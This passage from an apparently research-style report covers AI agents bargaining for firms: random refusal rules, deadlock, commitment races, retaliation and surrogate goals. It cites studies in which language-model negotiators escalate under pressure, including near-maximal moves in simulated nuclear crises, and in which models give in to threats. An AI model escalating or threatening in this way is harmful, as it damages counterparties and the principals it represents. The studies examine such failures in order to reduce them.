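Random refusals also require a good estimate of the surplus. Suppose the agent thinks there is 100 to share, but the surplus is really 60. If the vendor offers half, the agent sees an offer of 30 out of 100 and accepts 71 percent of the time, so the vendor earns 21 on average. If the vendor offers nothing, the agent accepts half the time and the vendor earns an average of 30, so the vendor does better by offering nothing. The opposite mistake is less serious, since an agent that assumes 60 when the surplus is 100 still gives the vendor a reason to offer 30. An agent that refuses at random should therefore use a low estimate.

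Against a vendor who sees the rule and cares only about profit, random refusals can't beat the best fixed demand. In Babaioff and colleagues' example, a fixed price of 50 earns the seller 25, the most that any method of selling can earn, including methods that use chance. Random refusals are useful mainly with vendors who don't adjust their offers or who have a different idea of what is fair.

### When both sides sincerely disagree

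The five definitions at the start of this section put the firm's fair gain anywhere from 27 to 50, so honest people could easily disagree about what is fair. Suppose the firm thinks it should get 5 out of 10 and the vendor thinks the firm should get 4. If both insist, they never reach a deal. If the firm's agent instead accepts an offer of 4 at random about 83 times in 100, the vendor offers 4. The firm then earns 3.3 on average and the vendor just under 5.

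The vendor earns no more than it would have by offering 5, so it has no reason to pretend to hold a different view. The share of deals that fail depends on how far apart the two sides are. If the vendor thinks the firm deserves only 3, for example, 29 percent of deals fail.

In 2013 Yudkowsky added that the penalty has to account for the other side's alternatives. Suppose the vendor can earn 2 elsewhere after a refusal. If the agent accepts an offer of 3 with a probability of 71 percent, the vendor averages about 5.6, which is more than its fair share. The agent has to accept less than 60 percent of the time to remove the advantage.

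Stuart Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky's post by suggesting a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. In the example, the vendor gets 5, the firm gets 4 and they discard the remaining 1, perhaps by giving it to charity. The firm does better than the 3.3 it would earn from random refusals, and the vendor does no worse. But other readers objected that each side would control only the other's payoff. A vendor could lower its view of what the firm deserves, or threaten to, without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a lower offer always slightly reduces the vendor's expected payoff.

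Some waste may be unavoidable. According to the *Ultimatum Game* page, Yudkowsky proposed his approach after Armstrong proved that a bargaining method can't both avoid all waste and give people no reason to lie about what they want.

### Trusting the dice

A vendor has to believe that the agent sometimes refuses and that chance really makes the decision. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee at a financial technology company who tried the idea by telling his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible performance rating. The chance was 100 percent for the best rating, 90 percent for an average one and 50 percent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. One reader warned that in a workplace less used to thinking about risk, the same announcement could permanently damage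 trust.

The employee had offered to prove that the roll was fair by publishing a scrambled version of a number in advance, so that he couldn't change the number later and his boss could check it afterwards. He could still choose a convenient number, unless his boss added a second number after the first was fixed. Without such proof, a firm might claim to refuse at random but secretly accept everything. Only vendors who see many deals could detect this. An agent that really accepts 71 percent of offers of 3 has about a 3 percent chance of accepting ten in a row.

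A refusal also has to end the negotiation. If the agent makes a new random choice each time, a vendor that repeats an offer of 3 has a 92 percent chance of acceptance within two attempts. Drawing a secret threshold before the negotiation and keeping to it would not solve this, even if the odds were chosen to give each offer the right chance of acceptance. The vendor could start at 0 and raise its offer by 1 until the agent accepted, and would earn about 8.2 out of 10 on average.

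Present language models can't reliably make random choices by themselves. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with 49 percent probability and "0" otherwise, and they answered "0" almost every time. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, two options and told them how often to choose each. For target probabilities between 1 and 99 percent, the models' average errors ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. When one option had a higher target probability, they nearly always chose it.

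This would be a serious problem for a refusal rule. Every chance of acceptance in the table above is more than 50 percent, so a model that always chooses the more likely option would accept every offer, and vendors would soon notice. Letting the model see its past choices doesn't solve the problem. When Foster did this, some models chose an option with a one-in-three chance exactly three times in nearly every run of ten. A vendor that knew the recent refusals could work out when the next low offer was likely to be accepted.

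Using an outside source of randomness mostly solves this. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) traces the failure specifically to generating random numbers. When Foster gave the models a tool that generated the numbers for them, the average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce. But when the models also had to choose their own strategy, they didn't always use the tool. In one game, Gemma 4 used it for only 7 percent of decisions in the versions where one prize was larger than the rest. The firm, rather than the model, should therefore set the chance of acceptance and have ordinary software make the draw.

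Even perfectly random refusals help only if the vendor responds to them. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that refusing in proportion to unfairness works only if the other side follows the same policy or takes your policy into account when choosing its offer. A vendor's agent might already have committed to offering 2 out of 10 without looking at the firm's rule. If the firm refuses this offer 37 percent of the time, it loses about 0.75 on average and can't change the offer, although it may discourage others from making the same commitment.

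## When both sides send agents that refuse: deadlock and escalation

A vendor can use a refusal rule as easily as a firm can. Suppose a deal would create a surplus of 100. If the firm's agent will accept no less than 40 and the vendor's agent no less than 50, they can still make a deal. If both insist on 60, they can't, and the two sides lose the whole surplus because each wanted a slightly better share.

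### Two demands of 60

Suppose each principal has to commit its agent to demanding either 60 or 40 of a surplus of 100, without knowing the other's choice. If both agents demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally.

| | Vendor demands 40 | Vendor demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm demands 40 | 50 each | Firm 40, vendor 60 |
| Firm demands 60 | Firm 60, vendor 40 | Nothing for either |

Each side does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. This creates two equilibria in which one side demands 60 and the other 40, and each side prefers the one where it demands 60. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the vendor demands 60 with probability *p*, the firm earns 60(1 − *p*) on average by demanding 60, and 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) by demanding 40. These are equal when *p* is one fifth, so each side demands 60 a fifth of the time, 4 percent of negotiations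 fail, and each side expects to earn 48.

This can happen even if nobody chooses a rule at random, as long as a fifth of firms and a fifth of vendors use the tougher rule and neither side can tell which rule the other is using.

Losing 2 each, compared with an equal split, is not a disaster. But the losses grow quickly when the tougher demand is greedier:

| Possible demands | How often each side makes the higher one | Negotiations that fail | Each side's average earnings |
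|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 40 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 or 30 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 or 20 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 or 10 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

A side that accepts a demand for 90 out of 100 gets only 10, so it risks only 10 by demanding 90 too. People can avoid most of these clashes if both think of the same number, as the students did in Chlaß and Miettinen's two-sided version, where nearly all ended up asking for about half. A firm and a vendor that disagree about what price is fair may have no such number.

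### Commitments that may not hold

In this game, both agents are certain to stick to their demands. In practice, a manager might overrule an agent, and neither side can be sure of this beforehand. In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who try to commit but learn only later, and privately, how much they would lose by backing down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that Crawford found some risk of disagreement is unavoidable when bargainers are unlikely to lose much by backing down.

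Weak commitments can cause more deadlocks than strong ones, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose two sides are dividing a surplus of 100, and each side's commitment to its demand holds with probability *q*. If only one commitment holds, the other side takes whatever is left. If neither holds, they split the surplus equally. When both sides demand 50, each is sure to get 50.

Now suppose the firm demands all 100 instead, and *q* is 20 percent. There is a 4 percent chance that both commitments hold and the firm gets nothing, and a 16 percent chance that only the firm's holds and it gets everything. Otherwise it still gets 50. It earns 56 on average, so the greedy demand is worth trying. If *q* is 60 percent, the same demand earns only 44. In this example, the firm gains from demanding everything unless commitments hold at least half the time.

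In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied negotiations in which making a commitment has a small cost. If the vendor will demand 50, the firm gets 50 whether or not it commits, so it saves the cost and stays flexible. But a vendor facing a flexible firm does better by demanding everything. The same reasoning applies to the firm, and trying to commit is still better than waiting when the other side tries too. Both therefore demand everything, and negotiations fail when both commitments hold, which happens with probability *q*². If *q* is one half, a quarter of negotiations fail, and each side earns 37.5 on average before paying for its commitment.

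*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, both sides know the cost of backing down, which rises with the amount they concede. If their demands clash, each side chooses whether to give in. If neither does, they start another round with new demands.

Suppose each side takes a penalty of 1 for every unit it concedes, and the vendor has demanded 70. If the firm also demands 70, the vendor would have to concede 40 to accept the remaining 30, which would leave it with −10, so it would rather have no deal. If the firm demands 60, the vendor has to concede only 30 to accept 40, which leaves it with 10. A moderate demand weakens the other side's commitment because backing down leaves that side with more.

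In some of the model's equilibria, the two sides start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds. But if they always drop a plan that both want to abandon, they agree immediately. Dutta thinks this assumption reasonably describes people who know each other well, so a firm and its regular supplier may have less to fear than strangers do when both sides use refusal rules.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

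If neither agent has to walk away, each may keep repeating its demand in the hope that the other will give in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this kind of standoff. In the model, a few bargainers are stubborn and will never accept less than a fixed share. The rest are flexible but can pretend to be stubborn, and they become more convincing the longer they hold out.

Suppose both sides demand 60 and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent. By giving in, a side would get 40 immediately. Waiting another day costs it 0.4, but if the other side gives in, it gains an extra 20. It is indifferent between the two when the other side has a 2 percent chance of giving in each day. In general, if one side demands *a* and the other *b*, the side demanding *a* gives in at a daily rate of

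*r* × (100 − *a*)/(*a* + *b* − 100)

where *r* is the daily cost of delay to the other side.

If each side has a 2 percent chance of giving in each day, half of the standoffs last longer than 17 days. If one in twenty bargainers on each side never gives in, all the flexible ones will have given in after about 150 days, and any remaining pair will never agree. A flexible bargainer earns 40 on average, the same as if it had given in on the first day, because the delay loses as much value as the two sides were fighting over.

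Moderation helps here too. If the vendor demands 70 and the firm demands 60, the firm would give in faster as time passed, so it would reveal sooner whether it was stubborn. To offset this, the vendor has to give in at the start 53 percent of the time. The firm earns about 46 on average, compared with 30 if it had also demanded 70. Abreu and Gul found that a bargainer is stronger if it demands less, if it is more likely to be truly stubborn, and if waiting hurts the other side more. When stubborn bargainers are extremely rare and have many different demands, the delays disappear and the more patient side gets the larger share.

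An AI agent can keep refusing indefinitely, but the firm that sent it may need the licence by Monday. A vendor who knows about that deadline can hold out, whatever the agent's instructions are.

### The race to commit first

A side that can show a binding demand of 60 before the other has committed will get 60, because the other side then does best by accepting 40. When they choose at the same time, each side expects 48, so both have a reason to commit first.

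The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, describes how this race can go wrong. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of something, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

How often both sides lock in their demands depends on how long verification takes. For example, suppose each side will lock in a demand of 60 at a random moment in a ten-hour period, unless it has already seen the other do so. If verification takes an hour, both will lock in 19 percent of the time, and each will earn 40.5 on average, less than the 48 they would expect without a race. If verification takes six minutes, both will lock in only 2 percent of the time. Real competitors might both lock in more often, because each would try to commit as soon as the period began.

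An agent could try to avoid deadlock by demanding 60 only if the other side hasn't made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if the other side knows the agent will back down, it has a reason to make such a commitment. An agent that expects this may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, describes a more careful conditional rule. An agent, Alice, demands everything if she can prove that the other agent, Bob, would eventually give in. Otherwise, she insists on at least half. Two agents with this rule should settle on an equal split, since neither would give in to a demand for everything.

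If Alice can't yet make such a commitment credible, she might refuse to learn anything about Bob's. A commitment she can't see won't influence her, so Bob has less reason to make one. The second players in Poulsen's experiment also gained by choosing not to look at the first player's demand. But Bob may stop looking too, and then both may commit blindly to incompatible demands.

### Walking away and threatening harm

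A clash can lead to something worse than no deal, because a vendor who loses a sale to a refusal rule may be angry, and the negotiation can escalate. Suppose the firm's agent refuses a price of 990 because of its threshold. The vendor doesn't know about the rule, takes the refusal as contempt, and raises its price to 995. The agent refuses again. The vendor then cancels a discount on another product the firm uses, and the firm threatens to publish a damaging review unless the vendor restores the discount.

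The agent's two refusals only withheld the firm's own business, which left the vendor where it would have been if the firm had never contacted it. The cancelled discount and the review would leave somebody worse off than that. A refusal rule gives an agent no reason to threaten this kind of harm, and a principal can forbid such threats while still allowing the agent to withhold business.

A refusal can sound like a threat. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between AI agents, classifies a message as threatening if it uses the prospect of bad consequences to pressure the other side into complying. A firm preference or ordinary refusal doesn't count unless the agent adds a threatened consequence, and a neutral explanation of the rules doesn't count either. By this definition, "I can't accept less than 40" is an ordinary refusal, while "Give me 40 or you'll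 get nothing" could count as a threat, even though both state the same threshold.

People often answer anger with anger. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) analyzes disputes between buyers and sellers, using GPT-4o to rate the emotion in each message. In disputes that ended without a resolution, sellers typically returned the buyer's anger, and the two sides grew steadily more hostile. The emotions people expressed predicted the outcome quite well, in some cases explaining almost half of the variation. This doesn't prove that anger caused the failures, since people may also get angry because they can see that a dispute is unlikely to be resolved.

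### When people can punish the punisher

The public goods experiments described earlier suggested that punishment can make people cooperate, but in most of them, punished players could not respond directly. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a step in which punished players could pay to punish whoever had punished them.

Players retaliated against 30 percent of punishments when their groups stayed together for ten rounds, and 25 percent when they met new groups every round. In the groups that stayed together, about 85 percent of retaliations were at least as severe as the original punishment.

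Punishment became much less useful as a result. These are the average contributions in the groups that stayed together, out of a possible 20:

| Version of the game | All ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 3.5 |
| Punishment with possible retaliation | 8.4 |
| Punishment without retaliation | 14.8 |

Even the 8.4 overstates cooperation, because contributions fell to about 3 by the last round. Only 30 percent of players contributed more after being punished, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's original experiment. One participant spent most of his money on 77 punishment points, and his group still didn't contribute more. In six of the ten rounds, groups earned less than they did when nobody could punish.

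There were only six of these groups, but Nikiforakis (2008) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*. Cooperation broke down because people became less willing to punish when the other player could retaliate. Players retaliated about a quarter of the time, partly for strategic reasons and partly to get even.

These results come from students in a laboratory and may not apply to vendors, but a firm can use them as a warning about its costs. Suppose a quarter of refusals led the vendor to do 20 worth of damage. Each refusal would then cost the firm an extra 5 on average, so the rule would be worthwhile only if more vendors believed it. If the firm retaliated each time, the cost would be higher.

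Retaliation may matter less when people can talk. Andrighetto et al. ran a similar public goods game and found that communication led to higher contributions and earnings whether or not players could retaliate. They found no sign that allowing retaliation reduced cooperation compared with earlier experiments that didn't allow it. An agent that explains its refusal might therefore provoke less retaliation than one that simply ends the conversation, although this experiment didn't test refusals.

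### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

Some people also punish those who have treated them well. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) studied 1,120 students in 16 places, from Boston to Muscat. The students played in groups of four for ten rounds and could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. In some places they mainly punished people who contributed less than they did, but in others they punished generous contributors just as severely.

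Revenge seems to be one reason. The students were not told who had punished them, but they could guess it was probably someone who had contributed more. In the pooled data from all 16 places, students who were punished more in one round spent more on punishing equal or higher contributors in the next. The effect was clear in seven places and weaker or absent in the others.

Where this antisocial punishment was common, groups cooperated less. When students could punish, they contributed 90 percent of their money on average in the most cooperative place and 29 percent in the least cooperative. In some places, being able to punish didn't increase cooperation.

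So a firm can't assume that a fair threshold will make a vendor accept a refusal calmly. A vendor looking for someone to blame might even treat the next firm that refuses an offer more harshly, especially if that firm's agent runs on the same AI model.

### Escalation between language models

Language models can fall into the same pattern, even without grudges. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Google's small model Gemma3-12B divide up space on a road, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both agents wrote a message and claimed a share of the road. They reached an agreement once their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

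Zhou and colleagues ran 1,080 negotiations, varying the traffic and whether the agents were told to be aggressive or fair. Agents reached agreement in 750 and failed in 330. The researchers counted an exchange as escalation if one agent pressed or dismissed the other and the other responded by increasing its claim. This happened at least once in every failed negotiation, but in only 2.7 percent of the successful ones.

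Negotiations could succeed despite hostile language. Agents under pressure reduced their claims more often in successful negotiations than in failed ones, even if their replies were also confrontational. Agreement was generally more common when at least one agent had instructions to be fair than when both had instructions to be aggressive.

The contrast between 100 percent and 2.7 percent probably makes escalation look more important than it is. Failed negotiations always lasted all five rounds, which gave the agents more chances to escalate, and increasing a claim makes agreement harder by definition. The same small model also classified the messages. And the agents didn't lose very much by failing to agree, because they still received road space in proportion to their traffic, with its value reduced by about a third for the delay. Agents that would get nothing if they failed to agree might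 behave differently.

Time pressure can also matter. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which language models played the leaders of rival countries in simulated nuclear crises. Each move had a score for how far it escalated the conflict, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The median score for GPT-5.2 was 175 when the crisis had no deadline and 900 when it did. Claude's median was about 850 either way, while Gemini's choices varied more.

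GPT-5.2 reached the maximum score of 1,000 twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents raised the move it had chosen. Those moves were scored at 950 and 725. When an agent escalates almost to the limit, an accident can take it the rest of the way.

A model playing a leader in a nuclear war game may behave very differently when buying software, and newer models have replaced GPT-5.2. But the effect of the deadline is worth checking in commercial agents, since many real negotiations have deadlines. A firm that tests its agent only without time pressure could miss its most aggressive behaviour.

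### Making deadlock less destructive

Two sides that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to agree on what happens if their talks fail. Suppose the firm and the vendor are negotiating to settle a legal dispute, and each again chooses between demanding 60 and 40. If both demand 60, they go to court, which leaves each 50 worse off than walking away would. Fear of this makes both more careful, so in the mixed equilibrium each demands 60 only 10 percent of the time. Only 1 percent of negotiations end in court, and each side expects to earn 49.

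Before the negotiation, each principal could decide what instructions it would give its agent if a deadlock meant going to court. The two could then agree that their agents will follow exactly those instructions, but will both walk away instead of going to court if their demands clash. The agreement changes the result only when the demands clash, in which case each side gets 0 instead of −50. Average earnings rise to 49.5.

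Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call this kind of arrangement a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement benefits at least one side and harms neither, and it is safe if this is true however the agents would have bargained. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) contrasts this with the simpler choice of whether to let two people play Chicken or give each of them 5 dollars, where the better option depends on how they would have played. The firm and the vendor don't have to predict how their agents would have bargained, or agree on who deserves 60.

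The arrangement requires the agents to bargain as they would have before. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that agents play two games the same way if the games have the same structure once obviously bad choices are set aside. Software may manage this more easily than people, who would find it hard to act as if they still feared a lawsuit.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another approach, renegotiation. If the agents' demands would clash and both have agreed to renegotiate, they look for an outcome that is better for both. Otherwise, each agent follows its original instructions.

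### Redirecting a threat

A similar idea, called a surrogate goal, can make threats less harmful. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of David, a restaurant owner. A fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about his business unless he buys an expensive advertisement. David could give his agent the surrogate goal of preventing the company from burning money, and instruct it to treat a threat to burn the same amount just as seriously as the original threat. The company could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what it wants. If the agent refused and the company carried out the threat, the company would lose its money but David's reputation would be safe.

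Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on older GPT models with 101 scenarios, each containing a normal threat and a harmless substitute that would be just as burdensome for the threatener to carry out. They wanted the model to be equally likely to give in to either. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). A three-step method worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects. The model was prompted to detect the substitute threat, translate it into the normal one, and then respond in a fresh conversation that never mentioned surrogate goals.

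In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone would choose the harmless threat, which would require the threatener to trust that the agent cares about it as much as a real one.

### Why the two sides might not agree to this

Each side must be able to verify that the other will keep to the arrangement, and both must choose the same one. The vendor might prefer a mediator to walking away, for example, if it expects the mediator to take its side. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so a firm that locks in its demands first could lose the chance to use them.

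A more basic objection is that making deadlock less painful may encourage people to risk it. If both principals in the legal dispute know that a clash no longer leads to court and choose their demands accordingly, they are back in the original game, where each demands 60 a fifth of the time and earns 48. That is less than the 49 they expected when they feared going to court. The arrangement helps only if they keep making the demands they would have made without it.

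The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and expects that agents will agree to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. How they could check this is an open question. A firm could show that its agent's instructions haven't changed since the agreement, but the vendor still wouldn't know whether the firm had expected an agreement when it wrote them.

For ordinary purchases, the easiest improvement may be a promise not to retaliate. A firm and its regular vendor could agree that a refusal ends only the current negotiation and doesn't affect their other business. Both would keep their thresholds and their right to walk away. Reducing the loss from a failed deal is riskier, because both sides may then demand more. Suppose the firm could extend its old licence for a few months after a clash, and the extension was worth 30 to each side. If each side still demanded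 60 a fifth of the time, their average earnings would rise from 48 to 49.2. But if both adjusted their demands, each would demand 60 half the time, a quarter of negotiations would end in a clash, and each side would earn only 45 on average.

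## What people ask of their agents, and how others treat those agents

So far, the firm has chosen its threshold by working out what would earn the most. Few people will brief an agent this way. They'll describe what they want in ordinary words, as Anthropic's employees did when Claude interviewed them about their items, asking prices and negotiating style. Their sense of fairness will get into those instructions, so some people may already be giving their agents a refusal rule without having chosen one as a strategy. Whether this helps them depends partly on how people on the other side treat software that turns them down.

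### Deciding before the offer arrives

In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) compared people who bargained for themselves with people who told a computer agent what to do. They ran four experiments with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants earned $2 plus tickets for a $30 lottery.

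In the second experiment, 198 people responded to an offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Some saw the offer and then accepted or refused it. The others programmed an agent beforehand by marking each possible offer as acceptable or not. Everyone played both an ultimatum game and an impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. Averaged over the two games, people who answered directly accepted 62 percent of these offers, while those who programmed an agent accepted only 39 percent. Those who programmed an agent accepted fewer offers even in the impunity game.

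One possible cause was that people who program an agent have to decide in advance. To test this, de Melo and colleagues ran a third experiment with 300 people and added a group who had no agent but still had to say which offers they would accept before seeing any. The table gives the results of this experiment and a fourth one on longer negotiations.

| | Answering directly | Deciding in advance without an agent | Through an agent |
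|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: unfair offers accepted | 62% | – | 39% |
| Third experiment: unfair offers accepted | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Fourth experiment: negotiations ending in a deal | 44% | – | 23% |

People who decided in advance without an agent were just as strict as people who programmed one. The researchers think that someone who has to consider every possible offer looks for a rule that covers them all and falls back on a norm such as fairness, while someone who has just been offered 3 tickets only has to decide about that offer.

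The form of the question may matter too. The paper cites an experiment by Sally Blount and Max Bazerman in which people cared even more about fairness when they had to decide on each possible offer before seeing the next than when they saw the whole list. An app that asks its users "Would you accept 10? Would you accept 20?" one at a time might therefore get higher thresholds than one that shows all the options together.

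Being stricter could not have earned these participants more tickets. The proposers were scripts that offered 2 or 3 tickets whatever the participant had decided, and even a real proposer couldn't have seen the agent's rule, so a rule for refusing offers could only lose deals. If the two offers were equally common, people who answered directly got about 1.6 tickets per game, and people who programmed an agent got about 1.0.

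### Teaching an agent to negotiate

The fourth experiment was closer to a real negotiation. Ninety-six people tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, negotiating the price, warranty and financing with a buyer. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller. The buyer was again a script. Its first offer was worth 30 points, and its offers had risen to only 140 by the sixth round, when the negotiation ended without warning. Sellers who had no deal by then got no lottery tickets.

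Some sellers negotiated directly, while others trained an agent by responding to three example offers for each round. The second group was told that the agent would learn from these examples how to handle any offer. Sellers who negotiated directly lowered their demands by 266 points on average, compared with 80 for those who used an agent. The agents' last demands averaged 484 points, compared with 307 for direct sellers, and the agents made about half as many deals.

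Deciding in advance may not explain all of this difference. In each round, one example offer came from the stubborn buyer's script, but the other two were more generous, and the best was worth 470 points. Sellers who trained an agent may therefore have expected a more generous buyer than they got, while direct sellers could see that the buyer was barely improving its offers.

People acting through an agent demanded more fairness from others, but they also made fairer offers themselves. In the first experiment, 197 people proposed how to divide 20 tickets. Those who programmed an agent offered 7.2 tickets on average, compared with 6.4 for those who made the offer directly.

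De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of people who programmed agents had mixed results. In some, the agents behaved much as their programmers did. In one by Avshalom Elmalech and colleagues, programming an agent brought people's decisions closer to standard game theory, which in a single ultimatum game would mean accepting very low offers.

### Who writes the instructions

Even if people are stricter on average, one firm's agent may be much stricter than another's because of who wrote its instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each person to write one prompt for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for 18,000 dollars and the buyer could get one from a dealer for 22,000, leaving a surplus of 4,000 dollars to divide. People could run practice negotiations before submitting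 their prompts. Their bonus rose with the surplus their agents won, and a failed negotiation counted as zero, so the writers bore the loss if an agent walked away.

Everyone had the same goal and the same information about the car. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, still explained about 17 percent of the variation in results, although the agents had no information about the writers. The prompts explained about 63 percent. Results varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated with each other as when people did, and using better models made little difference.

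These figures reflect everything that affected the surplus, including how agents opened and how fast they conceded, so they don't measure strictness alone. But they suggest that two employees of the same firm, each told to get the best price, could lead its agent to respond quite differently to a poor offer, perhaps without either employee thinking of this as a policy.

### Keeping the last word

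Many people don't want an agent to make the final decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined it. Players earned a bonus based on their gains, so refusing a good trade cost them money.

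Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. An adviser suggested what to do, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted without asking. Groups with access to the delegate captured about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups of people without AI, who had captured 54 percent in an earlier study. This difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Neither of the other kinds of help increased the gains nearly as much, but only 19 percent of players said they would choose the delegate again. The adviser was the most popular choice, at 44 percent.

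Players were especially reluctant to hand over the decision of how to respond to an offer, which is the decision a refusal rule governs. When they had a delegate, they used it for 49 percent of their own proposals but only 26 percent of their responses to other people's proposals. With a coach, they stuck to their first answer 96 percent of the time, whatever the coach advised.

This could undermine a refusal rule. Suppose an owner tells an agent to reject offers under 40, but asks to see each offer before the agent replies. People tend to be stricter when they set a rule in advance than when they look at an actual offer, so the owner might accept 30. Vendors would then have even more reason to expect the owner to overrule the agent.

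People probably already write stricter rules than they would follow themselves when they have to decide on particular offers in advance. The effect appeared in both of de Melo's experiments with responders, and Oosterbeek and colleagues also found in their review that people who decide in advance are more likely to reject unfair offers. The size of the effect is less certain. The gap was 23 percentage points in one experiment and 15 in the next, and it might be smaller if more than a few lottery tickets were at stake.

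The agents in these experiments also did exactly what people had specified for each offer. A language model given an instruction such as "get me a fair price" has to interpret "fair", and may accept offers its owner would reject.

### What people offer an agent

The first of de Melo's experiments suggests that vendors wouldn't treat an AI agent just like a human buyer. Proposers offered an average of 7.3 tickets out of 20 when they believed they were dealing with another participant, and 6.3 when they believed they were dealing with a computer agent that would decide on a participant's behalf. The responders were actually scripts that followed the same rule in both cases, so the difference came entirely from what the proposers believed.

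Participants accepted unfair offers about as often from people (50 percent) as from agents (52 percent). In earlier work, de Melo and colleagues found that people felt less guilt towards computers than towards people, but just as much envy when a computer made them an unfair offer. This would explain why people give less to agents but are no more willing to accept unfair offers from them.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a language model, GPT-5.4, instead of a script. They had 78 students in Osaka play ten rounds of a longer bargaining game over 100 points. The first player made an offer, which the second player could accept or refuse. If the second player refused, the second player made a counteroffer. The first player could then accept it or refuse it and make a final offer. Each refusal reduced the value of the points to 60 percent of its previous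 level for the first player and 40 percent for the second.

Almost nobody made an opening offer as low as the 16 points that standard theory predicts. In theory, the first player could take all 100 points in the last stage, which would be worth the same as 60 in the second stage. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 in the second stage and would keep 40, which is worth only 16 at the start.

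The experiment had three versions. In the first, students bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4, and nobody received the points it won. In the third, they also bargained with an AI, but each student had a 50 percent chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against someone else instead of their own earnings. Taking points from the AI could therefore cost another student money.

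| Opponent | Average opening offer by students | Unfair opening offers that students accepted | Opening offers refused by either side | Negotiations that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 41.7 | 85% | 15 of 130 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4, nobody gets its points | 38.2 | 86% | 38 of 260 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, a student may get its points | 38.3 | 98% | 24 of 260 | 0 |

Students offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and the possibility that a person would benefit from its earnings did not significantly change this. But it did make them more willing to accept offers of less than half from the AI, perhaps because a refusal could now hurt another student. The researchers had told students only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so students had to infer that the same was true of others.

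This is discouraging for the firm that wants to buy a licence. A vendor who knows that the agent represents a real company may be less likely to reject its proposals, but may not make it more generous offers.

### Being labelled as AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, by Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), describes a much larger experiment with a similar result. The researchers put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but everyone was human. Players didn't know their own label. Only 9 percent said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI.

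In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned an average of 73 pence per round, about 18 percent less than the 88 pence earned by players with the human label. When players with the human label faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Other players also left those with the AI label out of deals slightly more often, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals that included them.

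Some participants read that the AI players were acting independently, and others read that the AI players might be making decisions for people who had delegated to them. The gap was about 16 pence with the first description and 15 with the second. The second description gave players reason to think that a person would bear the loss, and in fact a person always did. There was little sign that this description narrowed the gap, although the experiment can't rule out a small effect.

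The gap also didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. The players labeled as AI were actually people, so they presumably objected to bad offers as people do, but their opponents didn't seem to learn to offer them more. But refusing gave a player little leverage in this game, because the other two players could make a deal without them.

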